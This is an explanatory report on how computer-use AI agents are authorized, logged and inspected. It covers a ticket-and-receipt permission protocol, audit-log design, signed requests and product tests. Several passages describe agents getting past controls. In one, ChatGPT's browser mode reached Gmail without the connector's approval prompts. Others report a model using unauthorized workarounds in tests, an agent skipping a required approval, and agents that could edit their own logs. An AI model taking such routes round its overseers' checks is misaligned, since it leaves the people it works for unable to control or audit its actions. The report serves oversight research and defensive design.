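1. List the routes. The deployer starts from the stored permissions and works backwards to every way of changing them, such as the sharing dialog, a command, an API operation, a script and an MCP tool. Software then confirms that every listed route passes through a checkpoint, by removing the checkpoint from a map of the system and testing whether any route still gets through.
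2. Translate the action into an effect. Each route has a translator that produces the same ten-part description, including who is acting, the operation, the resource and the recipient. The translator has to fill in default values. An API request without its "permission" line therefore becomes a grant of write access, and a rule that permits only reading will refuse it.
3. Issue a ticket. The checkpoint compares the effect with what the user authorized and with what the agent has already done in the task. If it finds no conflict, it records the current state of payroll and issues a ticket for this agent, effect, state and route.
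4. Check the state again. When the agent presents the ticket, the checkpoint translates the action afresh and confirms that the name "payroll" still refers to the same repository, that the authorization has not expired and that nothing else relevant has changed. If the agent presents a ticket for the dialog at the command line, the checkpoint cancels it and the agent has to start again from the translation, because the command may have different defaults.
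5. Commit the change. The system that stores the permissions uses up the ticket and grants the access in one indivisible operation, so the agent cannot use the ticket twice.
6. Obtain a receipt. The system returns a record of the state before and after the change, which can also serve as audit evidence. If no valid receipt arrives, the protocol treats the outcome as unknown, and the agent must find out what happened before trying again.

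Step 3 can also stop harmful combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document through one interface and sending it to an outsider through another. The protocol labels what the agent has read, and the checkpoint treats a later message containing that material as a disclosure.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document or granting access. Each family had five interfaces, making 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the software, producing 3,464 traces. Every trace ended in the outcome they had specified. The protocol committed 960 actions directly, refused 2,312, and committed another 192 after the agent had switched routes and obtained a new ticket.

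To find out which steps were necessary, they also tested a simpler system that applied one policy to all five interfaces. It handled 1,440 of the 1,732 scenarios correctly but failed on the 96 route switches, the 96 cases where the state changed before the commit, and the 100 harmful combinations. The protocol needs its tickets, second check and history to handle these cases.

The perfect score shows that the software works as designed. Zhu and Wang generated the scenarios themselves and did not connect the protocol to a live product. They have also kept the code and traces private, so other researchers cannot repeat the test.

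The protocol's main limit is that it covers only declared routes. If the deployer forgot that Dana can also get access through a team, the proof would still hold for the declared routes, but the agent could use the undeclared one. A general command line offers too many routes to list, and Zhu and Wang say it should expose a restricted set of operations or stay outside the protected system.

The protocol also does not easily fit ordinary screen control, because its graphical route starts from a form whose fields the software already knows. A raw click such as click(724, 610) is not enough. The final check also has to run where the permissions are stored. A company that uses GitHub could place a checkpoint in front of its own agent, but normally only GitHub could combine the ticket and the grant in one operation.

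### What a survey of 21 systems found

Michael and Roesner surveyed the wider field of permission systems up to early June 2026. They reviewed 21 systems that allow permissions to differ between users, and counted how many had each of three desirable features. Some systems had more than one of these features, so the counts overlap.

- Twelve demanded little effort from users, who could write rules in ordinary language or leave a model to predict them.
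- Eleven expressed their rules formally, in terms exact enough for software to analyse.
- Twelve enforced the rules deterministically, which meant that ordinary code or the user, and not a model, decided whether an action complied.

Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieved all three. One difficulty is that a sentence such as "colleagues may read payroll" is easy to write but does not specify who counts as a colleague. A model can turn it into exact rules, but may do so incorrectly. Users can write exact rules themselves, but they have to learn a rule language or label their data. Michael and Roesner think two systems came closest. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and deterministic enforcement but asks the user about exceptions on every query. AC4A accepts ordinary language but does not define its rules formally and relies on outside tools for enforcement.

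The conclusion may depend on how strictly one applies the criteria, since a system called FORGE appears in all three groups in the survey's own lists. In FORGE, a model translates users' sentences into formal rules, which ordinary code then enforces. Michael and Roesner consider the combination achievable and are surprised that nobody has managed it.

The study classifies CSAgent as easy for users and deterministic, but not as formal. Another common weakness it shares is that users cannot prevent or reverse the changes it can make by learning from their decisions to allow or refuse an action. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, although most of the five commercial agents in the study did. None of the 21 had a proof that its enforcement code worked correctly.

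### Structured interfaces, with the screen as a fallback

Many of these techniques exist to recover information that a call made in code already contains. For example, if GitHub offered agents an operation that could only grant read access, nobody would need to analyse source code or mask parts of a page to learn what the agent was about to do.

WebMCP, a proposed web standard, would let websites offer such operations to agents in a browser. A site can present JavaScript functions and annotated web forms as tools that an agent calls directly, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last*. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*, which announced the trial, says that the application, agent and user all still interact through the site's own interface. A supervisor could therefore check the structured call and also watch the page.

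The standard is unfinished. Google's Chrome team released an early preview in February 2026, and a public trial on live websites began with Chrome 149. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page said a similar trial in its Edge browser would expire on November 17, 2026. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reported in August that Firefox and Safari had not committed to the standard. According to Google's documentation, updated in October, the design may still change (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

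WebMCP also depends on website owners to add tools, and Chromium expects them to do so for high-value tasks. That may leave out the old expenses portals and government forms that make computer-use agents attractive. The commands that researchers packaged for desktop programs had similar gaps, so agents that prefer structured calls will probably still need to use the screen often.

Zhu and Cai recommend applying the same policy to actions on the screen as to tool calls. Suppose an employer gives an agent the grant_read tool and leaves the browser available for other work. The agent cannot make anyone an administrator with the tool, but it can do so with a click in the browser's sharing dialog. Agents can use unauthorized workarounds even when no one is attacking them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Anthropic's tests. An attacker might also benefit from making the tool fail, if the agent responds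 by opening a page that contains hostile text.

The shared policy has to refer to the effect, for example "this agent may grant only read access, and only to people the user has named". In the tool, a short check of the arguments can enforce it. In the browser, the employer needs a filter that examines outgoing requests, or a person who checks the account and role before the final click. If neither is available, the employer can remove the agent's access to the sharing dialog, though some grants will then have to wait for a person.

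Without an API, the employer loses the service's checks on arguments, its exact record of requests and its structured replies. A vendor can replace some of these by building tools around the existing screens or by writing rules from the source code, and a web application still sends requests that a filter can inspect. With an old, closed desktop program, the employer may have only a sandbox, a restricted account if the program supports one, and a person who approves the last step and checks the result.

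## Logs: what records of computer use can prove

Some wrong changes will get past both the permission system and the person who approves the last step. Suppose Sam, a manager at acme, asks an agent to give Dana read access to payroll, and six weeks later a colleague notices that she is an administrator. To find out what happened, an investigator needs an audit log that answers five questions:

- What changed? The log should contain Dana's role before and after the change, not only the request.
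- Who or what changed it? It could have been the agent, Sam working by hand, or another administrator.
- On whose authority? The log should include Sam's instruction and whether a person, a standing rule or an automated reviewer allowed the action.
- What had the agent seen? A hostile sentence in an issue, or a menu that moved, could explain the wrong role.
- Is the record complete? The investigator should be able to tell if an entry is missing or altered.

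### The same grant in three logs

The harness could record a correct grant in any of these forms. The values are invented.

An API call:

```
10:14:07  PUT /repos/acme/payroll/collaborators/dana-k
          {"permission": "pull"}   token 48213   reply 204
```

A command, using GitHub's command-line program:

```
10:14:07  account sam   exit code 0
          gh api -X PUT repos/acme/payroll/collaborators/dana-k -f permission=pull
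```

The last two clicks in the sharing dialog:

```
10:14:02  click(612, 455)   screen-0007.png
10:14:05  click(724, 610)   screen-0008.png
```

The API entry gives the person, the repository and the requested role, and the code 204 means that GitHub accepted the request. It does not give Dana's previous role. The command entry is just as exact, but the agent could have put the same request in a script and run `./grant.sh`. The command entry would then contain neither Dana's name nor her role, and the investigator would need a copy of the script as it was when it ran.

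Readers need the two images to interpret the click entries. If the agent had chosen "Admin", only the first pair of numbers would have been slightly different.

One advantage of click logs is that the saved screenshot can be the same image the model received, which makes it direct evidence of what the agent had seen. An agent that calls an API leaves no such evidence unless the harness also saves the text the agent read. Without that text, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a hostile issue or Sam prompted a request, because the two requests can be identical.

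None of the three entries records who or what authorized the action, but a harness can add that to any of them. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can stream its events to an employer's monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the events include whether the user approved or rejected each action or existing permissions allowed it automatically. They also include an identifier that links each action to the prompt that triggered it. When the automated reviewer decides, Anthropic records one of four verdicts: "allow", "block", "no_verdict" or "unavailable". Cowork denies the action unless the verdict is "allow", but the separate verdicts usually let an investigator distinguish a deliberate refusal from a check that failed to run.

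### Why screenshots are not yet an audit log

Microsoft said in February 2026 that the replays and action logs in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, show exactly what an agent saw and did. Images are good evidence of what was on the screen when the software captured them, but someone still has to work out what the agent did.

Working out from screenshots what an agent did takes skill. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, trained a model on 320,000 desktop examples to predict the action that connects two successive screenshots. The model had to distinguish the right button from similar ones and ignore unrelated changes. Coordinates in the log make this easier, because the investigator knows where the agent clicked and has to infer only the effect. But part of the effect may never appear on the screen. For example, a screenshot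 may show "Read" selected even though GitHub stored a different role.

The record also omits events between two screenshots, such as a warning that appears and closes while the agent sends a batch of inputs.

Images also take up far more storage than text. XLANG Lab counted an average of 318 tool calls per OSWorld 2.0 task. With one half-megabyte image per call, each task would produce about 160 megabytes of images. A company running a hundred such tasks a day would store about 16 gigabytes of images daily, compared with 32 megabytes for text entries of one kilobyte each. The company could also search the text directly, but to find every change to Dana's account in the images, it would first have to run text recognition on all of them.

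The images contain much that the investigation does not need, such as Sam's notifications, his other browser tabs and perhaps the payroll data itself. Text logs have this problem too. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* warns that nothing masks passwords or personal data in the transcripts Anthropic supplies to employers. But a program can remove a known password from text fairly easily, while in an image it has to find the password first.

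Microsoft notes that Copilot Studio's "Data without screenshots" setting affects only the advanced logs, so the agent's ordinary transcripts still include screenshots. In a presentation of the product, Microsoft says that only the agent's owner can open the screenshots in the agent's history. This restriction protects other people's privacy, but the owner may be the person whose conduct is in question.

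Anthropic replaces every image in its transcripts with a placeholder. If Claude clicked on a point on the screen, an employer would see the coordinates but not what was displayed there. The automated safety checks on Claude's browser actions can examine the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy with its record of the check. Anthropic may therefore have a screenshot that isn't available to the employer's investigator.

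A reasonable compromise would be to keep screenshots for a long time only when the agent changes something, and to delete the rest after a few days. For Dana's grant, that would mean keeping the last two. But the software would have to recognize which clicks change something, which again requires information about their effects.

### When the application's log names only the person

GitHub attributes a change to the account that made it. When Claude works in a user's own Chrome browser, it uses the accounts already signed in there, and Anthropic says Claude's traffic looks to a website like traffic from the user's device. So GitHub's log would show Sam's account whether he or the agent clicked "Add dana-k to payroll". The investigator could compare the time of the change with the harness's log, but Sam may have been using the same browser in the same minute.

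Switching to an API does not by itself solve this problem. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, the log entry for a change of billing plan, for example, can include the account, the type of programmatic access, the token and its permissions. But if the agent uses a token that Sam created for his own scripts, the log still shows Sam's account, and the token does not distinguish the agent from the scripts. The agent needs a credential that no other person or program uses, and preferably its own account.

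A separate account raises the opposite risk, that the log records the agent but not the person who set it to work. GitHub avoids this for its coding agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes entries that mark the actor as an AI agent and include a session identifier and the name of the person who initiated the event. Administrators can filter for these entries over the last 180 days. Each change that the cloud version of Copilot saves to a repository also lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Since March 2026, each change has included a permanent link to the session's log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

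If Copilot had made Dana an administrator, the investigator could use entries like these to identify both Sam and the session. But GitHub can apply the label only when it has information that an agent is acting, and it has none about an outside agent clicking in Sam's browser.

Microsoft gives agents their own identities through Entra, its system for managing accounts. It records when an agent with an Entra Agent ID signs in, but an employer needs other logs to see what the agent did afterwards. The agent may also use different credentials for the website it operates. If it signs in there with an employee's password, the website will record its activity under the employee's name. Copilot Studio's computer-use log helps with this because it lists the credentials used in each run.

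### What a signed web request proves

A website can recognize an agent, even one using a person's account, if the company behind it signs the agent's requests. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an internet standard, defines how to attach a cryptographic signature to a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adapts the standard for agents and other automated visitors. It is a September draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, so details may change.

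1. The agent's provider creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. The agent's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. These must include the name of the destination website or the full address of the page, as well as the web address that leads to the public key. The software adds a creation time, an expiry time and a fingerprint identifying the key.
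3. The software computes a signature with the private key and attaches it to the request in a header, a line of information that accompanies the request. Two more headers contain the list of signed parts and the address for finding the key.
4. The website fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.
5. If the check succeeds, the website can record the address of the key as the agent's identifier and decide what this agent may do.

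A request to add Dana might look like this, again with invented values and a shortened signature:

```
POST /acme/payroll/add-person
Host: github.com
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1796120047;expires=1796120107;keyid="Qm7x";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:pX9d:

person=dana-k&role=read
```

Here "@authority" stands for github.com. The signature covers that name and the key's address, but not the last line. Anyone who obtained the request before it expired could change "read" to "admin" without invalidating the signature. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, which is a long time for a request that changes permissions.

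An agent can prevent this by also signing the method, the path and a digest of the body (a short value computed from the body, which changes if the body changes). Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and because requiring it would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise stream. Websites have good reason to require it from agents that change accounts or make payments.

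Even then, a valid signature proves only that someone with a private key for that address signed those parts. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent's intentions are good, or whether Sam authorized the change. Meunier and Major leave the identity of human users out of the protocol, and warn that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. GitHub would still identify Sam from his signed-in session, so the session and the signature together would show that an agent acted through his account.

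A missing signature does not show whether a person or an agent made a request, because most web requests are unsigned. GitHub could not conclude from an unsigned request that Sam had clicked the button himself. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is partly about an agent that allegedly did not identify itself.

A signature is difficult to check weeks later unless the website kept the signed parts of the request and a copy of the public key. The website needs its own copy because providers are supposed to replace their keys regularly and remove old ones. After a provider removes a stolen key, websites may still accept signatures made with it until they refresh their copies.

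### Receipts from the system that made the change

The best evidence of what changed comes from the system that stores the permissions. The agent's account is much weaker evidence, because the model may have misread the screen or followed a hostile instruction. OpenAI therefore advises developers to check the actual outcome. In one of its sample programs, the model fills in a visitor badge for Mira. The program then reads the page and stops with an error unless it finds "Badge ready: Mira".

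Such a check still relies on what the page displays, whereas the receipts in Zhu and Wang's authorization protocol come from the system that makes the change. Each receipt identifies the task, the request, the route and the effect. It also includes digests of the state before and after, and a sequence number that rises with each change. For Dana, the two states would be "no access" and "admin", which would establish what happened. The investigator would need saved copies of the states, though, because nobody can read a state from its digest.

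The protocol treats the outcome as unknown when a receipt is missing. Suppose, for example, that an agent sends a payment and the connection breaks before the bank replies. If the harness logs "failed" and the agent tries again, the bank may pay twice. The protocol gives both attempts the same identifier, so the protected system can reject the second if the first went through.

Zhu and Wang distinguish receipts from signed records of decisions. A signed record that the policy allowed Dana's grant may be authentic even if the grant failed or the software recorded the wrong arguments before signing.

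Ordinary services offer less. GitHub, for example, returns only a success code for a grant, which is closer to an acknowledgement than a receipt. An employer can get better evidence by reading Dana's role just before and after the call, though another administrator could change the role in between. Some entries in GitHub's audit log include a request identifier, which would help match them to a harness log that saved the same identifier, but a harness that only sends clicks would not normally see it.

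Receipts don't show who authorized a change or what the agent had seen. Only the harness is likely to have that information, so an investigator needs both the receipts and the harness's records, and a reliable way to match them.

### What Copilot Studio and Cowork now record

Copilot Studio has the most detailed log of screen control among the products discussed here. For each run, it can store the screenshots, the type, coordinates and time of every action, the websites and applications visited, and the number of times the agent turned to a person. By default, it deletes the advanced logs after seven days, but an administrator can keep them indefinitely or send audit logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance system. Unless acme had changed the default, the advanced logs would have been deleted five weeks before anyone noticed Dana's role. Microsoft's documentation covers a preview version,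 so these details may change.

In a help page archived on March 31, 2026, Anthropic said Cowork activity was missing from its audit logs, data exports and Compliance API, the interface through which employers retrieve records. It told customers who needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. The API now covers Cowork on the desktop, the web and phones. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, an undated announcement, describes this coverage as a beta feature for Enterprise customers. Customers on the cheaper Team plan can still use the event stream, but Anthropic says the stream does not replace audit logging for compliance.

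Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes the separate audit log export as a much narrower download of organization events. Employers will not find the content of Cowork sessions in it.

| Record | Main contents | Main omissions | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio's advanced log | Screenshots, coordinates, times, credentials used | Screenshots, if an administrator turns them off | 7 days by default |
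| Anthropic's transcripts of sessions on users' computers | Prompts, replies, tool calls and text results | Images, the model's reasoning, events on the device that never reached Anthropic | 6 years by default |
| Cowork's event stream | Tools used, success or failure, approval decisions | Prompts, replies and tool inputs, unless an administrator turns them on | As long as the employer chooses |

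Anthropic's transcripts show what users asked Claude to do and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If Claude runs a script that deletes ten files, the transcript contains the command and whatever text came back, but no independent record of the deletions. The employer can get such a record by running its own security software inside Cowork's virtual machine, a feature in beta on macOS and Windows.

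The transcripts are also weak evidence that something did not happen. Anthropic captures a session on a user's computer only if the user is signed in with their employer's Enterprise account and the employer has already enabled the API. An investigator who requests a missing session gets the same error whether it never existed, belongs to another organization, has passed its retention period or falls under an agreement not to retain data. A company that copies the records into its own system can permanently miss a session that Anthropic was still processing if it asks only for sessions active since exactly the time of its last check.

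The event stream numbers its events, which should make gaps easy to spot. However, the numbering restarts when a paused session resumes, so an investigator also has to compare the events' timestamps. An agent with a command line may also be able to edit logs on the machine where it works, so the employer should store its copy of the logs somewhere the agent cannot reach.

### Record-keeping duties under the EU AI Act

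The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The Act lists what each entry must contain only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. Both providers and the organizations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Copilot Studio's default retention period of seven days would be too short for logs covered by this requirement.

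The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The design must let supervisors interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and must help them remember that people tend to trust automated results too much. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Whether these duties apply to a computer-use agent depends on its purpose, not on whether it uses a screen or an API. The high-risk list includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that gives Dana access to a repository would normally fall outside the list, while one that clicks through a recruitment website to rank candidates would probably be covered. An employer who uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose may also take on a provider's legal duties, which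 are much heavier than a user's.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to December 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies to employers is the one in the Act's current text.

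## Inspections of agents on the market

An employer choosing an agent needs to know which limits, approval prompts and logs it has, and whether they still apply when the agent does a task a different way. Documentation can show that these controls exist, but usually someone has to try the product to find out whether the agent can get around them.

### What 30 products disclosed by the end of 2025

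*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, using information public by December 31, 2025. The researchers opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. "None found" therefore means that the researchers found no public information about a feature, which the product may still have.

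The Index divides the products into 12 chat applications with tools, 13 enterprise platforms for automating business tasks, and 5 browser agents. The browser category also covers agents that run directly on a phone or desktop. The Index rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only observe.

| | Browser agents (5) | Chat applications (12) | Enterprise platforms (13) |
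|---|---|---|---|
| Typical autonomy | Levels 4–5 | Levels 1–3 for assistants that wait for the next prompt | Levels 1–2 during design, often 3–5 once running |
| Typical approval steps | Only for high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying | Command-line agents ask before editing files or running commands | The business chooses them when it builds the agent |
| Safety fields with no public information | 24 of 40 (60%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |

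Browser agents had the most autonomy and few approval steps. This seems to support the suspicion about screens, but the Index groups products by how people use them, not by how the agents act. For example, it counts ChatGPT Agent as a chat application, although that agent clicked through websites in a remote browser. Perplexity's Comet also operates websites, but the two agents gave their users very different control. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, while Comet carried on by itself once it had started. Agents on six enterprise platforms could also work without any human involvement after an event such as a new email started them.

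The eight safety fields include sandboxing, evaluations and outside testing. Enterprise platforms had the largest share of missing information, even though their agents tend to be more limited in what they can do. The five browser agents lacked information in about five of the eight fields on average, but five agents are too few for a reliable percentage. Replacing one of them with Claude Code, the only product with information in all eight fields, would lower the group's share of missing fields from 60% to 48%.

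According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model, for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. Two of the four, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, work through screens, while Codex and Claude Code work mainly through commands.

Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four that act autonomously did not: Alibaba's MobileAgent and three enterprise platforms, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, a user can stop a faulty agent only by stopping every agent or withdrawing the deployment. The browser agents Comet and Browser Use gave people little chance to intervene before a task ended. Ten of the 30 products showed detailed traces of the agent's actions and reasoning, and another six showed summarized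 reasoning without a detailed record of tool use.

Website operators had little help in recognizing these agents. Only seven of the 30 published stable identifiers, meaning a fixed name sent with each web request and a list of network addresses. Six sent requests that looked like ordinary browser traffic, with Chrome's identifying text and a home or local network address. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Twenty-one of the products had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

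### How reliably Operator asked for confirmation

The Index records whether a product has approval steps, but not how often they appear when they should. OpenAI measured this for Operator, which it released in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the agent made 13 troublesome errors on 100 realistic requests when it ran without safeguards. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

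OpenAI's main remedy was to have the model ask the user before completing actions such as purchases and emails. On 607 test tasks in 20 risk categories, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. At that rate, an agent that took 50 such actions in a week would take about four without asking. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain the calculation. Because the two figures are so close, OpenAI may have assumed that users catch every error they are asked about, which participants in approval experiments did not come close to doing.

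The model decided when to request confirmation, so it did so only if it recognized that the next click was important. With a coded interface, the harness could have required approval for every call to an operation named "send".

For websites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services, OpenAI added a simpler rule called watch mode. Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after returning. Software can apply this rule reliably because it can check which website is open. It can detect that someone is present, but not whether they are paying attention. The system card does not include how many mistakes watch mode prevented. By the end of 2025, five of the 30 products in the Index offered something similar, including Opera Neon.

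Operator also had a monitor that paused the task if the screen seemed to contain a prompt injection. The model needed this help because it was susceptible to 23% of 31 test injections, down from 62% without safeguards. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, if each of the 318 tool calls in an average OSWorld 2.0 task produced a new screen, the monitor would needlessly pause the task about once.

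The monitor may also catch fewer new attacks than its success rate suggests. After testers discovered some in one session, OpenAI raised the rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The quick repair is encouraging, but an attacker with a new method could succeed more often until OpenAI learned of it.

### Gmail through a connector and through a browser

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator's remote browser with a command line and with connectors, which are coded links to services such as Google Drive. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes the resulting agent, which can reach the same information in several ways.

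*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was running, 16 let users configure the agent's scope, and 14 let users specify policies. These counts don't show whether a control covers every way an agent can act. A product that asked for approval before every API call but never before a click would still count as having approval steps.

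Michael and Roesner found a gap of this kind when they tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. They used clean environments and accounts created for the tests. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. Then they repeated simple tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each permission setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

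In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every permission-governed action it took through its connectors. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off these requests or approve actions in advance. In agent mode, the remote browser had no permission settings, and ChatGPT freely accessed Gmail there.

This is the clearest case in a commercial product of an agent bypassing a control on the coded interface by using the screen, because little else differed between the two modes. Both were part of ChatGPT and reached Gmail, and the researchers tested them within the same few weeks. OpenAI had attached the approval requests to the connector, so they did not appear when the agent reached the mailbox through the browser. OpenAI could have required approval for Gmail access by either route.

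Agent mode had other safeguards. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations for high-impact actions, watch mode on certain sites and monitoring for prompt injection. If a website required a login, the agent paused so the user could take over the browser and sign in. A user would therefore normally have signed the agent in to Gmail at some point. But signing in gave it access to the whole mailbox, and no setting allowed it to read email but not send it.

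Michael and Roesner conclude that users had no opportunity to approve or refuse agent mode's actions. OpenAI's description could still be accurate if the model decided when to ask for approval and none of their tasks prompted it to. Michael and Roesner do not report that the browser sent an email without asking, so their finding is stronger evidence about access to the mailbox than about the most harmful things an agent could do there.

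Employers had to block the two routes separately. They could disable an app for agent mode in their own settings, but they had to ask OpenAI to block the browser from the corresponding website. They would also have had trouble checking which route the agent had used, because the compliance logs contained the conversation but not the agent's individual actions.

The walkthrough revealed a failure in the coded interface too. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created one without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. A draft does less harm than a sent email, but a coded interface clearly does not guarantee an approval prompt, though it does make such a failure easier to prove. The browser's console had logged the tool call as not requiring approval, so the researchers didn't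 have to rely on Claude's explanation that it had inferred permission from their request.

Other permissions were hard to withdraw or adjust. When a user reopened an old session, Cowork still had its folder access, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. Codex users could turn the automated reviewer on or off only for all the tools in a session at once.

One walkthrough cannot show how common any of these problems is. The sample covered two companies and only one remote browser, too few to estimate a rate of escape through the browser. Michael and Roesner had selected prominent products, set a few simple tasks and could not inspect the closed software. They point to a broader survey of 18 web agents, which Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026. They report that the survey found that overly coarse permissions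 were widespread, as were missing or deceptive options for withdrawing them. They say it also found that the system could receive broader access than users had approved in a single interaction.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer now

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, the product with the Gmail gap, and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which it announced on July 9, about a month after the walkthrough. Willison (2026) explains in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that the name covers two products, one in the cloud and one that can run programs on the user's own computer.

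The table compares the cloud product's browser with two agents that work on the user's own machine.

| Product | Permission before it starts | Later confirmations | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Each new website, by default | Actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | A remote browser with its own sign-ins |
| Codex on a Mac | Each application | File edits and commands follow separate session settings | The user's applications |
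| Claude in Chrome, manual mode | A plan that lists the websites | Downloads, sensitive information and new authorizations | The user's Chrome browser |

The cloud browser closes part of the gap by asking the user's permission for each new website. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user can instead let ChatGPT check web addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. The user can also allow or block individual sites. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* found in August that the strictest setting, "Always ask", was the default.

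With that setting, the agent should ask before it opens Gmail. But permission for a website covers everything from reading one message to searching the whole mailbox, whereas the connector requires approval for each action. OpenAI says ChatGPT will ask separately before consequential actions, such as making a payment. As with Operator, this seems to depend on the model recognizing that an action is consequential, and OpenAI's guide does not give a success rate.

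The browser can also now sign in to websites. In July, according to OpenAI, it could not sign in or complete payments, and a task that required either had to stop. It now stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. The password goes through a form that the model cannot see. Users no longer have to watch, because the task continues after they close the computer and pauses when the user is needed.

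With Codex, OpenAI has moved far from watch mode. In January 2025, Operator stopped if the user left an email page. Sixteen months later, MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported that users could send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate approved applications while the Mac's screen was off and locked. Nobody can watch the clicks when the screen is off, so supervision then depends on limits, prompts and records.

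The limit on applications is also weaker than it may look, because it depends on OpenAI's software working correctly. Codex itself asks which applications it may use, but it needs macOS permissions for screen recording and accessibility, and heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* points out that these fundamentally let it do anything on the computer. OpenAI also treats permission to use an application as separate from the sandbox rules for files and commands. An employer should therefore check whether an agent that may not delete a file by command can delete it by clicking in an approved application.

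Other OpenAI products work in the user's own signed-in browser. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* is for sites, such as Gmail and Salesforce, where the agent needs the user's session, and it asks for approval for each website. Rijo reported in October 2026, in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, that ChatGPT can also act in open Chrome tabs in Work mode but can only read them in Chat mode. The cloud browser cannot access the user's existing sign-ins, which makes it easier to confine. It still identifies itself to websites through signed requests. The security company HUMAN recognizes it under its old name, ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's cloud browser allowlisting*.

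For both the cloud browser and Codex, OpenAI recommends using a connected app or plugin when one can do the job directly, but the browser may still offer a way around the limits of that app or plugin.

Anthropic's browser agent has three modes. In manual mode, the user approves a plan and Claude then works independently on the listed websites, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In automatic mode, Claude reviews each action for safety and returns to asking the user if the review repeatedly blocks it. In the third mode, "Skip all approvals", Claude acts without asking the user and without automatic checks. Employers on the Team and Enterprise plans can restrict Claude to approved sites or block particular ones, and users can see a history of the permissions they have given.

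In every mode, Claude may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files and messages, and it must get explicit permission before it modifies permission settings. That last rule seems to cover adding Dana to payroll. But Anthropic also says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in the third mode, and doesn't explain in the guide which statement takes priority. An employer could find out by creating an empty test repository, choosing "Skip all approvals" and asking Claude to add a reader.

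## Evidence from use: usage data, user studies and incidents

Inspectors can establish whether a product has an approval prompt, but not whether its users read it. Records of real use help show whether they do, but most published figures describe developers approving text commands from command-line coding agents. Those figures are only indirect evidence about an office worker whose agent clicks through an expenses portal.

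### What a 97% approval rate measures

Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put that rate at 93%.

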